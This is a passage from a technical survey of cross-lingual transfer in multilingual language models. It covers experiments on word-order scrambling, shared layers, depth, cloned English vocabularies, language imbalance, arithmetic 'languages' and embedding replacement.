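Spanish accuracy on XNLI was still 62.5 percent with every pair swapped, so a model can do fairly well on this task by learning which words occur in the same sentence. Performance on name recognition fell far more, and in Hindi the models failed completely. But pretraining on scrambled text probably made the models worse at English too, so these drops in performance don't measure transfer alone.

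Scrambling a sentence destroys both the order of its phrases and the phrases themselves. Chai, Liang and Duan (2022), in *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual Masked Language Models*, separated these two effects. They used a parser to divide English sentences into constituents, which are groups of words that belong together, such as "in India". Constituents can contain smaller constituents. In one version of the English corpus, they shuffled the parts of each constituent but kept its words together, so "Mandyakoppalu is a small village in India" might become "is in India village a small Mandyakoppalu". In another version, they shuffled all the words freely. They pretrained and fine-tuned on the altered English and left L2 unchanged. The table gives XNLI accuracy, with the English score from the English–Spanish model.

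| English text | English | Spanish | Russian | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| normal | 84.0 | 78.1 | 73.9 | 69.5 |
| shuffled within groups | 81.9 | 76.4 | 71.3 | 70.2 |
| all words shuffled | 70.5 | 39.8 | 35.1 | 39.2 |
| no pretraining | 56.7 | 34.3 | 35.2 | 34.4 |

Free shuffling left the model fairly good at the task in English but unable to transfer that ability. The two kinds of shuffling moved words about equally far, by 31 and 34 percent of the sentence length on average, so distance doesn't explain why their effects differed. Chai and colleagues conclude that the key to transfer is composition, the building of larger meanings from smaller ones.

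Their follow-up suggests a more modest conclusion, that keeping some words next to the words they belong with is enough for XNLI and the full hierarchy of phrases matters much less. When they broke up three quarters of the groups before shuffling, Spanish accuracy was still 74.2 percent. It fell to 39.8 percent only when they broke up every group. On a test of finding a sentence's translation, which uses shorter sentences with fewer groups, the score fell more steadily as they broke up more groups.

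The free shuffle did much more damage here than in the earlier experiment, where Spanish kept 62.5 percent. One difference is that the earlier experimenters scrambled both languages, while Chai and colleagues scrambled only English. Two languages without word order may be easier to match than one with order and one without.

Ordinary differences in word order had little effect on XNLI accuracy. Chai and colleagues moved English verbs after their objects, prepositions after their nouns, or adjectives after their nouns, and no change shifted L2 accuracy by much more than a point. Turkish puts verbs last, and giving English the same order raised Turkish accuracy only from 72.5 to 73.3 percent.

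Reversing the word order completely does far more harm than shuffling words within groups. When Dufter and Schütze reversed every sentence of the cloned English Bible, their translation-matching score fell from 0.70 to 0.01, although the model predicted hidden words as well as before. In their full-sized model, reversing the German text lowered German accuracy on XNLI from 57 to 41 percent and left English and Hindi accuracy about the same. They suspect that the position vectors are responsible. The first word of an English sentence corresponds to the last word of its reversed copy, and the position of that last word changes with the length of the sentence. But shuffling within groups also moves words to different positions, and it did little harm. Another possible reason is that reversal always breaks the local patterns of English. An article that comes before its noun in English always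 follows it in the reversed copy, whereas shuffling leaves it before the noun about half the time.

Deshpande and colleagues measured how much joint training adds for each kind of change in their altered copies by repeating the transfer test with a model that had never seen the copy in pretraining. If joint training helps, the jointly trained model should do much better. The figures are in points below the score from fine-tuning on the copy itself, averaged over English, French, Arabic and Hindi.

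| Change in the copy | XNLI, joint training | XNLI, copy never seen | Names, joint training | Names, copy never seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| new script | 1.0 | 36.7 | 1.9 | 82.6 |
| word order of another language | 0.9 | 1.1 | 14.6 | 16.6 |
| random word order | 3.6 | 8.6 | 26.3 | 35.4 |
| reversed word order | 10.2 | 13.0 | 49.1 | 46.7 |

Joint training made up for a change of script but hardly helped with reversed text, even though the reversed copy shared all its tokens with the original. On name recognition, the jointly trained model did slightly worse than one that had never seen reversed text. In the second row, realistic changes in word order lowered the score by less than a point on XNLI but by nearly 15 points on name recognition. This limits what we can conclude from Chai and colleagues' results, because they tested only tasks that classify or match whole sentences, where word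 order matters least.

### Shared layers and positions

Wu and colleagues tested which parts of a network two languages have to share. Starting from their eight-layer masked model, they gave each language its own copy of the embeddings, the lower layers, or both. The top layers had to stay shared because the XNLI classifier uses their output. These are the accuracies on XNLI.

| Separate for each language | French | Russian | Chinese |
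|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 73.6 | 68.7 | 68.3 |
| embeddings | 72.7 | 63.6 | 60.8 |
| layers 1–3 | 72.4 | 65.0 | 63.1 |
| embeddings and layers 1–3 | 69.2 | 61.7 | 56.4 |
| layers 1–6 | 61.9 | 43.6 | 37.4 |
| embeddings and layers 1–6 | 51.6 | 35.8 | 34.4 |

Five shared layers were enough for substantial transfer, but two were enough only in French. The paper describes the bottom row as random performance, which is accurate for Russian and Chinese but not for French, where the score was 51.6 percent.

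The separate parts were frozen during fine-tuning, so with six separate layers, only the top two layers and the classifier could learn the task from the English examples. That must limit the scores to some extent, but the French model had the same restriction and reached 61.9 percent, so two layers can learn a good part of XNLI. Most of the loss in Chinese is therefore a failure of transfer.

Wu and colleagues suggest that sharing works because the two languages have similarly shaped representations, and a network can save capacity by overlapping them. When English and French share the upper layers, training favors lower layers that represent both in the same form. On this view, the shared layers align the two languages' representations, but much of the structure in those representations would arise in each language anyway. Zhou and colleagues likewise judge that a substantial part of the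 common representation is already present in monolingual models. In a preliminary experiment, they joined two such models into a bilingual system that came close to a jointly trained one.

Separating the embeddings did more harm than removing shared tokens alone. Chinese fell to 60.8 percent, compared with 67.7 percent when only the vocabularies were separate. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to the output layer, which also became separate because it uses the same matrix as the embeddings. But each language also received its own position vectors, and Dufter and Schütze found that separating those did more damage than separating any other single item. Because the output layer and the position vectors were separated together, the experiment doesn't show which caused the difference.

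### Network size and depth

If networks align languages to save space, a network with spare capacity should keep them apart. Dufter and Schütze tested this by making their small network twelve times as wide and training it on the same Bible text. The score fell from 0.70 to 0.58 because words matched their translations less often, though whole sentences matched at least as well as before. Size had a much larger effect when the languages also had separate position vectors, with a score of 0.30 in the small network and 0.01 in the large one.

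The corpus had only 228,000 words, however, and the large network came close to memorizing it. With more text, larger networks generally transfer better. *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT* reports results for twelve-layer models of different widths, trained on Fake-English and Russian with about a gigabyte of Wikipedia text for each language. It measures transfer by the gap between the XNLI scores in the two languages, where a smaller gap means better transfer. The gap was 18.9 points with 4 million parameters, 15.0 with 12 million, 13.3 with 133 million and 14.2 with 283 million. If a shortage of parameters were what made a network share representations between languages, the smallest network should have had the smallest gap, but it had the largest. Dufter and Schütze themselves doubt that anyone could easily build a network with more parameters than it needs for the 104 Wikipedias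 used to train mBERT.

Depth had a clearer effect. The same experimenters varied the number of layers and narrowed the deeper networks to keep each one near 135 million parameters.

| Layers | Fake-English | Russian | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.6 | 45.0 | 21.6 |
| 2 | 73.7 | 55.7 | 18.0 |
| 4 | 76.9 | 59.0 | 17.9 |
| 6 | 78.3 | 63.1 | 15.2 |
| 12 | 79.0 | 65.7 | 13.3 |
| 18 | 79.1 | 66.0 | 13.1 |
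| 24 | 78.9 | 67.6 | 11.3 |

Up to six layers, the networks improved in both languages, so better transfer may have come from a better model. From six to 24 layers, the Fake-English score hardly changed while the Russian score rose by 4.5 points, which suggests that depth itself helps transfer. The last increases in depth made little difference, though. When the experimenters changed only the number of attention heads, the parallel units within a layer that gather information from other positions, the gap between the two scores varied from 12.2 to 15.5 points with no trend. Differences of two or three points between single runs may therefore be noise, but the ten-point difference between one layer and 24 is too large to be noise.

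### Aligned embeddings

Word order, text sources and shared tokens may all affect transfer by influencing whether corresponding words end up with similar embeddings. Deshpande and colleagues checked for this similarity in their copies with a new script, where every token has exactly one counterpart. They measured how often the nearest embedding in the other language belonged to the token's counterpart. This percentage is the measure that correlated so closely with transfer on XNLI. Its rank correlation with transfer was nearly as high for recognizing names (0.93) and tagging parts of speech (0.89).

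Each correlation is based on only about half a dozen conditions, and a third factor could drive both quantities. The conditions included copies made from the same sentences as the original, from other Wikipedia text, and from general web text. Transfer worsened in that order, and moving from Wikipedia to web text lowered scores by 17 points on name recognition but only two on XQuAD. A difference in subject matter could be such a third factor, since it could make the embeddings harder to align and also hurt name recognition directly.

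An intervention by Dufter and Schütze gives stronger evidence. During training, they replaced 30 percent of the masked words with a similar word from another language instead of a mask symbol. They found these words by training static word vectors on each language and matching them with an algorithm that needs no dictionary. XNLI accuracy rose from 57 to 61 percent in German and from 45 to 54 percent in Hindi, while English stayed about the same. Nudging words toward their approximate translations therefore improves transfer, and it helped more in Hindi, which is more distant from English.

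Good transfer doesn't require complete alignment. *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT* reports that the model trained on Fake-English and Spanish scored 78.5 percent when premise and hypothesis were both in Fake-English, 70.9 percent when both were in Spanish, and only 57.9 percent when the premise was in Fake-English and the hypothesis in Spanish. The paper suggests that the model decides partly by matching words between the two sentences. A classifier that checks for repeated words can transfer to Spanish even if the model's representations of Spanish words don't closely match those of their English counterparts. Some of the transfer measured on XNLI may work this way.

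### Two copies of English that did not help each other

*The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation* (Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) found almost no benefit from joint training when a model was trained on equal amounts of two clones of English. This is unexpected because the clones perfectly meet both conditions that seemed sufficient in the experiments so far, similar structure and enough shared layers.

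The experiment used a twelve-layer autoregressive model with 85 million parameters, excluding embeddings. It was trained on 1.2 billion tokens of English books, with each passage randomly assigned to one of two vocabularies that shared no tokens. Performance was measured by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among at each step, so lower is better. A model trained on all the text in a single vocabulary reached 21.9, and one trained on half the text in a single vocabulary reached 25.3. The model trained on both vocabularies, with half the text in each, reached 26.1 in both, which is worse than training a separate model on each half.

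The result changed when one clone dominated. With 90 percent of the text in the first clone and 10 percent in the second, perplexity in the rare clone was 32.8, compared with 48.4 for a monolingual model trained on the same small amount. To express such gains, Schäfer and colleagues divide the number of tokens that a monolingual model would need to reach a given perplexity by the number that the bilingual model actually saw in that language:

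token efficiency = tokens a monolingual model would need / tokens seen in that language

The rare clone had 120 million tokens, and a monolingual model would have needed about 250 million to do as well, so its efficiency was 2.08. In the equal mix, efficiency was 0.89, so adding the second language made performance worse.

The networks also differed internally. With equal shares, the embeddings of corresponding tokens had an average cosine similarity of 0.02, about the same as random pairs. With a dominant clone, it was 0.28. (The main text gives this figure for a 90/10 mix and an appendix for 95/5.) In the ninth layer, the vectors for the same passage in the two clones had a similarity of 0.56 in the equal mix and 0.94 in the unequal one. Gradients, the directions in which training on a passage changes the network's parameters, also became more alike. Their similarity for the same passage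 in both clones was 0.07 in the equal mix and 0.53 in the unequal one. Training on one clone thus tended to improve the other as well in the unequal mix, but mostly did not in the equal mix. Models fine-tuned on language-understanding tasks in the first clone also did better in the second when the first had dominated pretraining.

The effect was stronger with more training and in larger networks. After 4.8 billion tokens, the 90/10 model was better than the 50/50 model in both clones, even though it had been trained on only a fifth as much text in the rare clone. A network with about 300 million parameters gave the same result with the original amount of text.

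Imbalance at each moment of training seems to be what matters. In one run, the first clone made up 90 percent of the text in the first half and 10 percent in the second, so the totals were equal. Perplexity for the two clones was 26.5 and 24.4, compared with 26.1 for both in the steady equal mix. With three times as much text, the alternating schedule beat the steady one in both clones. But the languages had to overlap in time. When the researchers trained the model on only the first clone and then only the second, it forgot the first, and its perplexity in the second was 31.4, much worse than a monolingual model achieved with the same amount of text.

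Sharing can also arise without a dominant language. With ten equal clones, efficiency was about 1.7, even though each had only a tenth of the text. Schäfer and colleagues suggest that a network without enough capacity to handle ten languages separately has to reuse the same components across them, in line with the capacity argument of Dufter and Schütze. Making one of the ten clones dominant raised the efficiency of the others to about 3.6.

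These results show that similar structure and shared layers are not enough to explain cross-lingual transfer, at least for autoregressive models of this size. They also fit the earlier contrast between masked models, which transferred almost perfectly between English and Fake-English, and the autoregressive models of Kallini and colleagues.

### Unequal shares of real languages

The effect was much weaker with English and French. The table compares token efficiency in the two settings. Each pair of figures lists the dominant language first, which is English in the English-French setting.

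| Mix | Two English clones | English–French, disjoint vocabularies | English–French, shared tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0.89 and 0.89 | 0.85 and 0.82 | 0.91 and 0.88 |
| 90/10 | 1.00 and 2.08 | 1.00 and 1.05 | 1.00 and 1.27 |

French gained a little from being the rare language, and more when it shared tokens with English. In this real language pair, however, longer training erased the gain, and with shared tokens the efficiency of French fell below 1. A larger network nearly doubled that efficiency. No schedule that alternated between the two languages improved both over an equal mix.

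An unequal mix did not bring English and French closer together inside the network. With shared tokens, the gradient similarity for translated sentences was 0.14 in the 90/10 model and 0.17 in the equal one. French may therefore have gained because a language with little text benefits more from any help, not because imbalance made the network share more. Schäfer and colleagues regard the question as open. They suggest that small models depend on surface patterns, which cloned languages share and real languages don't, and that larger models might behave differently.

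In *Language Exposure Matters*, Hwang, Edman and Fraser (2026) trained 110-million-parameter autoregressive models on English, Dutch and Chinese Wikipedia, with 100 million tokens in total. An equal mix averaged 46.23 over a broad set of tests in the three languages. Nine of fifteen unequal mixes beat it, and the best, with 60 percent Dutch, averaged 46.67. Hwang and colleagues trained each model only once and gave each mix its own tokenizer, so a lead of less than half a point for the best of fifteen mixes is weak evidence that imbalance helps. The results do suggest that moderate imbalance does no great harm.

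The order of training mattered much more. For each unequal mix, they also trained a model on the dominant language alone and then on equal amounts of all three, using the same text in total. Mixing the languages from the start was better in all fifteen comparisons. With 80 percent English, the mixed model averaged 46.6 in Dutch and 44.4 in Chinese, while the staged model averaged 40.8 and 40.2. This is the most direct evidence from experiments on real languages that learning languages at the same time helps. However, the staged models continued the first stage's learning-rate schedule into the second, so the model updates may have been smaller for the languages added later.

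Evidence from larger models also suggests that the training text doesn't need to be balanced across languages. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) reports that models pretrained at large scale on unbalanced text learn grammatical abstractions that generalize across languages as well as those learned from balanced text. The comparison uses already trained models that differ in more than their language mix, so it can't show that imbalance helped.

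Similar languages still share more than dissimilar ones. In *On the Acquisition of Shared Grammatical Representations in Bilingual Language Models*, Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025) controlled how much text small models saw in each language and the order in which they learned the languages. They tested structural priming, in which a sentence in one language makes the same construction more likely in a following sentence in the other. Priming was less reliable between less similar languages, and its strength depended on which language came first, even with the amount of text controlled.

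Joint training with a second language also changes how a model represents English. *Double Trouble* (2026) compares the English representations of models trained only on English with those of models trained on English and one other language, such as Chinese or French. The bilingual models differed from the English-only models more than the English-only models differed from one another. This held whether the models were trained on the same amount of English or the same amount of text overall. The differences were larger in the vectors for words in context than in the token embeddings. They showed no clear relation to how different the second language was from English.

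### Why a network may keep two languages apart

Something in the training data may determine whether a network shares what it learns across languages. Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* by training autoregressive models of about two million parameters on invented facts, such as "Alice Brown was born in Berlin". They wrote the facts in sentence templates from two artificial languages. The templates had no tokens in common, but names, cities and years were the same in both languages. Some facts appeared in both languages during training and the rest in only one. They tested whether a model that had seen a fact in only one language could complete it in the other.

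All the models recalled facts almost perfectly in the language in which they had learned them, but accuracy in the other language ranged from 40 to 100 percent. The outcome depended on an early phase of training, when the successful models developed similar internal vectors for sentences about the same fact, while the models that later failed did so for sentences in the same language, whatever they were about. Blum and colleagues measured this by dividing the similarity between versions of a fact in different languages by the similarity between versions in the same language. This ratio correlated with final cross-lingual accuracy at more than 0.95.

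They trace the difference to two properties of the data. The first is how well the language of a text predicts the answer. Spanish text mentions Spanish cities more often than German text does, so early in training a model can improve its guesses just by recognizing the language. To test this, they added new facts that made each answer equally common in both languages, without adding any facts that appeared in both. Accuracy across languages rose, but it fell when they added the same facts in a way that exaggerated the differences in frequency. The second property is how easy the languages are to tell apart. With disjoint vocabularies, a single word identifies the language, while a model that reads one character at a time needs many characters.

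This account may also explain the English clones, although neither group tested it on them. Each clone is instantly recognizable, and knowing which one is in use rules out half the vocabulary at every step. Blum and colleagues draw on earlier theory that networks first learn the features that explain the most variation in the data. The choice of clone explains the most variation in an equal mix and less in a 90/10 mix, where nine passages in ten come from the same clone. In the 90/10 mix, the network may therefore begin to process both clones in the same way before it has learned to separate them.

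## When a shared network matches meanings without shared tokens

If two languages share no tokens and the training text contains no translations, a network has only indirect evidence that "dog" and "perro" mean the same thing: each occurs with its own language's words for barking, tails and owners. Those words have to be matched too, but the whole pattern of relations may allow only one way of pairing the two vocabularies. In *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, Riemenschneider and Frank propose the Relational Identifiability Hypothesis, which holds that such relations help a network align two languages by ruling out wrong pairings.

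The basic idea is older. *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems* (2019) applies it to images and words by building a table of similarities among the concepts in each system and comparing the tables under different pairings. *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (2022) argues that translation may still succeed with little common ground if the source language is complex enough. Both involve a deliberate search for the right pairing. Riemenschneider and Frank ask whether ordinary training gives corresponding words similar vectors inside a single network, without anyone fitting a map between them. The claim that it does is stronger than the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which concerns compatibility between separately trained models.

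### Two languages for arithmetic

Riemenschneider and Frank tested the hypothesis on arithmetic with only 113 numbers. Addition and subtraction wrap around at 113, as hours do at 12, so 110 + 5 = 2. Each of the two "languages" has its own tokens for the numbers, the operations and the equals sign. An input consists of an operation, two numbers and an equals sign, and the network has to predict the answer in the same language. The network is a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and vectors of 128 numbers. The two languages share that layer but have separate input and output parameters. The network trained for 50,000 steps on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and was tested on the other 70 percent.

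Networks like this one typically solve modular addition by representing each number as an angle on a circle and adding the angles, as on a clock face. They use several circles at once, each with a different spacing between consecutive numbers.

The researchers compared five sets of operations: addition alone, subtraction alone, addition with subtraction, addition with the maximum of two numbers, and addition under two different names. The last set controls for the extra training that a second task brings. For each set, they analysed 20 models that answered at least 98 percent of the unseen problems correctly in every task and language.

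### Which numbers the operations settle

The argument is easier to follow with five numbers instead of 113. Suppose the second language writes 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 as A, B, C, D and E. A learner who knows arithmetic but not the letters sees every true addition, such as B + D = E (1 + 3 = 4). The table shows a wrong dictionary that fits all these additions. A letter can have one value in a question and another in an answer, because the networks have separate parameters for the two roles.

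| Letter | True value | Wrong value in a question | Wrong value as a sum | Wrong value as a difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| D | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| E | 4 | 4 | 0 | 3 |

With this dictionary, B + D = E becomes 3 + 2 = 0, which is true modulo 5. A + A = A becomes 1 + 1 = 2. The other additions work too, because the dictionary changes each number *x* to 2*x* + 1 in questions and 2*x* + 2 in sums, and

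(2*a* + 1) + (2*b* + 1) = 2(*a* + *b*) + 2

Any multiplier *k* from 1 to 4 and any offset *d* from 0 to 4 would work equally well, with *kx* + *d* in questions and *kx* + 2*d* in sums. Only one of these 20 dictionaries is correct. Changing the offset changes the value of every answer, so addition doesn't determine what any single answer means. For 113 numbers there are 12,656 such dictionaries, and Riemenschneider and Frank prove that no others preserve addition.

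In subtraction, the offsets cancel:

(2*a* + 1) − (2*b* + 1) = 2(*a* − *b*)

The wrong dictionary therefore needs the values in the last column, where A has its true value, 0. Every dictionary must give A the value 0 as a difference, because A − A, B − B and the rest all equal A, and any number minus itself is zero. The other letters' values can still vary with the multiplier. If a model learns addition and subtraction with the same answer tokens, the offset must be zero throughout. This leaves four dictionaries, but zero is still the only answer they all translate correctly.

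The maximum rules out every dictionary except the true one. It uses ordinary order, with no wrapping around. Since the maximum of B and B is B, a letter must have the same value in questions and answers. E is the maximum of any pair that contains it, so E must be 4. D is the maximum of any pair that contains it but not E, so D must be 3, and so on down to A.

An answer is identifiable, in the paper's terms, if every dictionary that preserves the tasks gives it the true value. A network can still fail to match an identifiable answer across languages. Each language has its own input and output parameters, so the network could solve every problem while using unrelated vectors for the same number in different languages.

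### A shared space with unmatched numbers

For each language, Riemenschneider and Frank averaged the network's final vector at the equals sign over all problems with the same answer, then subtracted that language's overall average. If the network represents 37 the same way in both languages, its two vectors for 37 should have a cosine similarity near 1.

They also measured a looser kind of similarity. In each language, the answer vectors vary mainly along about eight of the 128 possible directions, which together define a subspace. The overlap between the two languages' subspaces would be 1 if they were identical and about 0.21 if they were random. Finally, to test transfer, the researchers fine-tuned each model in one language to classify whether the result of a problem is 0, or whether it is 1, and then tested it in the other language, where guessing would score 50 percent.

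| Operations | Answers they settle | Subspace overlap | Cosine for zero | Cosine for other answers | Transfer, "Is it 0?" | Transfer, "Is it 1?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| addition | none | 0.944 | 0.051 | 0.015 | 49% | 49% |
| addition twice | none | 0.928 | −0.083 | 0.003 | 49% | 55% |
| subtraction | zero | 0.889 | 0.907 | −0.016 | 85% | 49% |
| addition and subtraction | zero | 0.855 | 0.792 | 0.032 | 81% | 52% |
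| addition and maximum | all | 0.924 | 0.875 | 0.843 | 78% | 77% |

With addition alone, the two languages used almost the same subspace, and both depended on it. Removing the subspace found in one language lowered accuracy in the other by nearly 99 points, while removing one from a separately trained model lowered it by only 0.1 points. But the vectors for matching numbers had almost nothing in common. The two languages were like two clock faces printed on the same disc with the numbers in different places, so a classifier that learns the position of 0 in one language will have the wrong position for the other.

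A model can therefore share machinery between languages without matching their meanings, and zero-shot transfer needs matched meanings. Even with a common subspace, the two languages may not share the whole computation, since the researchers did not establish that both use the same circles. For natural languages, *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations* (2022) found that languages in a multilingual model occupy similar subspaces once each language's average has been subtracted. The addition models had that property without matching any numbers between languages, so it doesn't by itself show that a model aligns words with the same meaning.

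The other conditions closely matched the predictions. Pretraining on subtraction aligned zero but not other numbers, and only the question about zero transferred. Both questions transferred after pretraining on the maximum, which aligned numbers in general. The pattern held when the researchers froze the network and trained only the classifier, where the models that had learned the maximum scored 76 and 74 percent. The alignment must therefore have come from pretraining.

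A stricter test gave a much weaker result. The researchers entered a problem in one language and checked which of the other language's 113 answer tokens got the highest score. For the models trained on addition and the maximum, the correct token scored highest only 12.5 percent of the time. That is well above chance (0.9 percent), but far too low for the network to answer one language's questions in the other. The result may be weaker partly because the researchers subtract the averages before computing the cosine, so the cosine ignores any constant difference between the languages. The network must also distinguish the correct answer from 112 others, some of which may have similar vectors.

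Even where readout worked, it sometimes worked in only one direction. Of the 20 models trained only on subtraction, 11 mapped zero to zero in both directions and nine in only one. In the direction that failed, a model mapped zero to the same wrong number in an average of 95 percent of problems.

### How well the experiment isolates relations

The best evidence for the hypothesis comes from changing the network but not the training data. Riemenschneider and Frank trained 20 more models on addition, making each number use the same parameters in questions and answers but still sharing none of these parameters between languages. In the five-number example, this forces *kx* + *d* to equal *kx* + 2*d*, so the offset must be zero and A must mean 0. If identifiability matters, zero should now align even without subtraction, and it did. Models read zero correctly across languages 85.6 percent of the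 time, compared with 1.3 percent for the other numbers and 1.6 percent for zero in the original addition models.

The result for the maximum is harder to interpret, because taking the maximum makes some answers much more common than others. Over all pairs, 112 is the maximum 225 times and 0 only once, whereas every sum and every difference occurs 113 times. A network could match numbers partly by how often they occur as answers, without using the relations between them. The results for zero don't have this problem. Both languages trained on the same pairs of numbers, so any chance differences in frequency were the same in both, but the addition models had that clue too and didn't align. No models were trained on the maximum alone, so we can't tell whether addition contributed anything.

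In some conditions, the researchers had to train many models to get 20 that passed the 98 percent threshold: 72 on addition and the maximum, and 51 on subtraction alone. Most of the rejected models in the first group only just missed the threshold, while those in the second failed to learn at least one language. If aligned languages are easier to learn together, keeping only the successful models would make alignment look more common than it is. The accepted models also varied widely, with an average cosine of 0.843 and a standard deviation of 0.22.

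### Why clones of English stay apart

English has far more relations between its words than arithmetic has between its numbers. Almost any reshuffling of its vocabulary would produce text that no longer looks like English, so it should be possible to work out which words match in two English clones. Yet when Schäfer and colleagues trained a model on equal amounts of both clones, the two stayed unaligned.

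Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, found the same in autoregressive models of 360 million and 7 billion parameters. They also tested whether facts carry over. Into the training text they mixed documents about 2,048 invented facts, such as "Cultramive is a company that sells silver-plated bicycles". Each fact appeared 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each clone, in every combination. They then asked multiple-choice questions and estimated how much accuracy rose with each exposure in the language of the question (*β*<sub>same</sub>) and in the other language (*β*<sub>other</sub>):

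transfer score = 100 × *β*<sub>other</sub> / *β*<sub>same</sub>

A score of 100 means that reading a fact in the other language helps as much as reading it in the language of the question. The clones scored −2.6 in the smaller model and −1.5 in the larger one, both within the margin of error of zero. Training both clones on the same documents, apart from the invented facts, didn't help; the score was −0.1.

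The network nevertheless learned much the same arrangement of words for each clone. The researchers fitted a linear map from one clone's embeddings to the other's, using 80 percent of the frequent tokens, and tested it on the rest. Corresponding tokens had a cosine similarity of 0.012 before mapping and 0.560 after. By measures that ignore rotation, the two clones in one model were no more alike than embeddings from separately trained models, so training them together added nothing to the similarity that English text already produces.

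A network can therefore fail to match tokens across languages even when the relations among them determine the correct pairing. Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, show that training can fail to find a shared solution that a network of the same size can represent. They trained autoregressive models with between 1 million and about 1 billion parameters on up to eight clones of English. When corresponding tokens started with identical embeddings, the model learned as efficiently as it did from ordinary English. When all tokens started with random embeddings, it didn't find a shared solution even after 131 billion tokens, and its predictions got worse as the number of clones grew. The invented facts in the experiments by Gaber and colleagues also reached a transfer score of 78.6 when corresponding tokens started with identical embeddings.

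A network can learn which tokens correspond without pooling what it learns from them. Howe and Wingate added training passages that gave a text in one clone and then repeated it in another. Their 15-million-parameter models soon predicted the second half almost perfectly, which requires matching the tokens. But this improved their predictions of ordinary text only when there were eight clones and enough translations. The largest model benefited with eight clones only when at least half of its training data was translations, and it didn't benefit at all with two. The addition models did the reverse, sharing machinery without matching numbers.

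Weight decay may explain why the arithmetic models succeeded where these failed. This training setting steadily shrinks a network's weights, and so may favour solutions that use the same weights for both languages. In Howe and Wingate's experiments, stronger weight decay made translations useful with six clones as well as eight, though it had no effect without translations. Riemenschneider and Frank set it to 1.0, five times the highest value Howe and Wingate tried, but they also used a far smaller world and trained on every example at every step. Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time, so this explanation remains a guess.

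The arithmetic results show that languages can align even when they are easy to tell apart. Every token in those experiments reveals its language, as with the English clones, so the account of Blum and colleagues would lead us to expect separation. But the numbers aligned across languages once the tasks included finding the maximum.

Clones of English can sometimes align without shared words, as they did in the small masked models that Dufter and Schütze trained on the Bible. Reversing the word order of one clone destroyed that alignment, even though a reversed text keeps all the information about which words occur together, and a codebreaker could still use it to pair up the vocabularies. But the network can't process the reversed word order in the same way as the original. A network may be able to match meanings only when it can already handle the relations between words with the same computation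 in both languages.

Shared tokens give more direct evidence. When Gaber and colleagues let the English clones share the most frequent 2 percent of their tokens, which make up half of the running text, the transfer score rose from about zero to 59.9. When the clones used the same set of tokens but with different meanings, the score was −2.6.

Real languages gained much less from matched words. Gaber and colleagues replaced almost every Arabic word with an English translation, while keeping the Arabic word order and grammar. The transfer score between English and Arabic rose from 0.9 to 12.6, but with a shuffled dictionary it was only 3.0. So even with nearly all the words matched, reading a fact in the other language was worth about an eighth as much as reading it in the language of the question. It may be worth even less, because the score assumes that every exposure adds the same amount.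 A curve with diminishing returns fits the data better, and it gives scores of 0.15 before the replacement and 0.49 after it. Gaber and colleagues prefer the simpler estimate because the curve doesn't reliably estimate the value of a foreign exposure. By either estimate, the English clones with no shared tokens scored close to zero.

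## Giving a monolingual model new word embeddings

Artetxe and colleagues gave an English model a new embedding matrix for a second language and left its other layers unchanged, which removed both shared words and joint training. If such a model can do a task in Spanish after training on English examples, the layers that combine words into sentence representations must compute something useful for Spanish too.

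### Four steps from English to L2

The method trains the embeddings and the body at different times.

1. Pretrain BERT on the English Wikipedia for 250,000 steps.
2. Freeze the transformer body, set the English embedding matrix aside, and learn a new matrix for L2 from scratch, with another 250,000 steps of the same training on the L2 Wikipedia.
3. Put the English matrix back and fine-tune the body on labelled English examples, keeping the English embeddings frozen.
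4. Replace the English matrix with the L2 matrix from step 2 and test the model in L2.

In step 2, the model predicts hidden words in Spanish sentences using the English body. Training traces the error back through the frozen layers and changes only the Spanish embeddings. The body already predicts "barks" well when the vector for "dog" is nearby in the sentence, so one way to reduce the error is to give "perro" and "ladra" vectors like those of "dog" and "barks". Training uses no dictionary, but Spanish text is easiest to predict when Spanish words have vectors that the body can treat like those of their English counterparts.

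The new matrix has 24.6 million values. The frozen body has twelve layers, each with four attention matrices of 768 × 768 and two larger matrices of 768 × 3,072. Leaving out some minor terms, that makes

12 × (4 × 768² + 2 × 768 × 3,072) ≈ 85 million

Step 2 therefore trains a little over a fifth of the model's weights. The two vocabularies share only five special symbols, including the front marker and the mask, and step 3 fine-tunes the embeddings of those symbols on English.

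Artetxe and colleagues also tried three additions to the basic version. First, because languages order their words differently, they let step 2 learn separate position vectors for L2 instead of reusing the English ones, which adds only about 0.4 million values. Second, they added small random numbers to the embeddings during English fine-tuning, because the L2 vectors that the body receives in step 4 won't lie exactly where the English ones did. Third, they inserted adapters, which are small trainable layers, at two places in each layer of the body. The adapters are trained on L2 text in step 2 while the original weights stay frozen.

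### How close the method came to joint training

The scores in the table are averages that include English. Each addition builds on the row above it. The jointly trained models learned English and one L2 together, with the same separate vocabularies.

| Model | XNLI | PAWS-X | MLDoc | XQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| new embeddings only | 67.8 | 86.0 | 81.2 | 61.1 |
| + L2 position vectors | 69.1 | 86.9 | 80.0 | 56.8 |
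| + noise | 70.0 | 82.7 | 76.7 | 57.8 |
| + adapters | 69.5 | 82.0 | 79.3 | 66.8 |
| joint training on two languages | 71.1 | 87.5 | 80.8 | 67.0 |
| mapped static word vectors | 60.1 | 83.5 | 82.3 | 39.5 |

On XNLI, new embeddings alone came within 3.3 points of joint training, and adding position vectors and noise narrowed the gap to 1.1. That version got 74.1 percent right in French, 70.6 in Chinese, and 62.5 in both Hindi and Swahili. It scored higher than multilingual BERT, which had trained on all four languages, by 12 points in Swahili and by less than three in each of the others. The comparison favors the model with the English body, because multilingual BERT had to divide one vocabulary among 104 languages, but pretraining the body only on English evidently did not hurt accuracy much.

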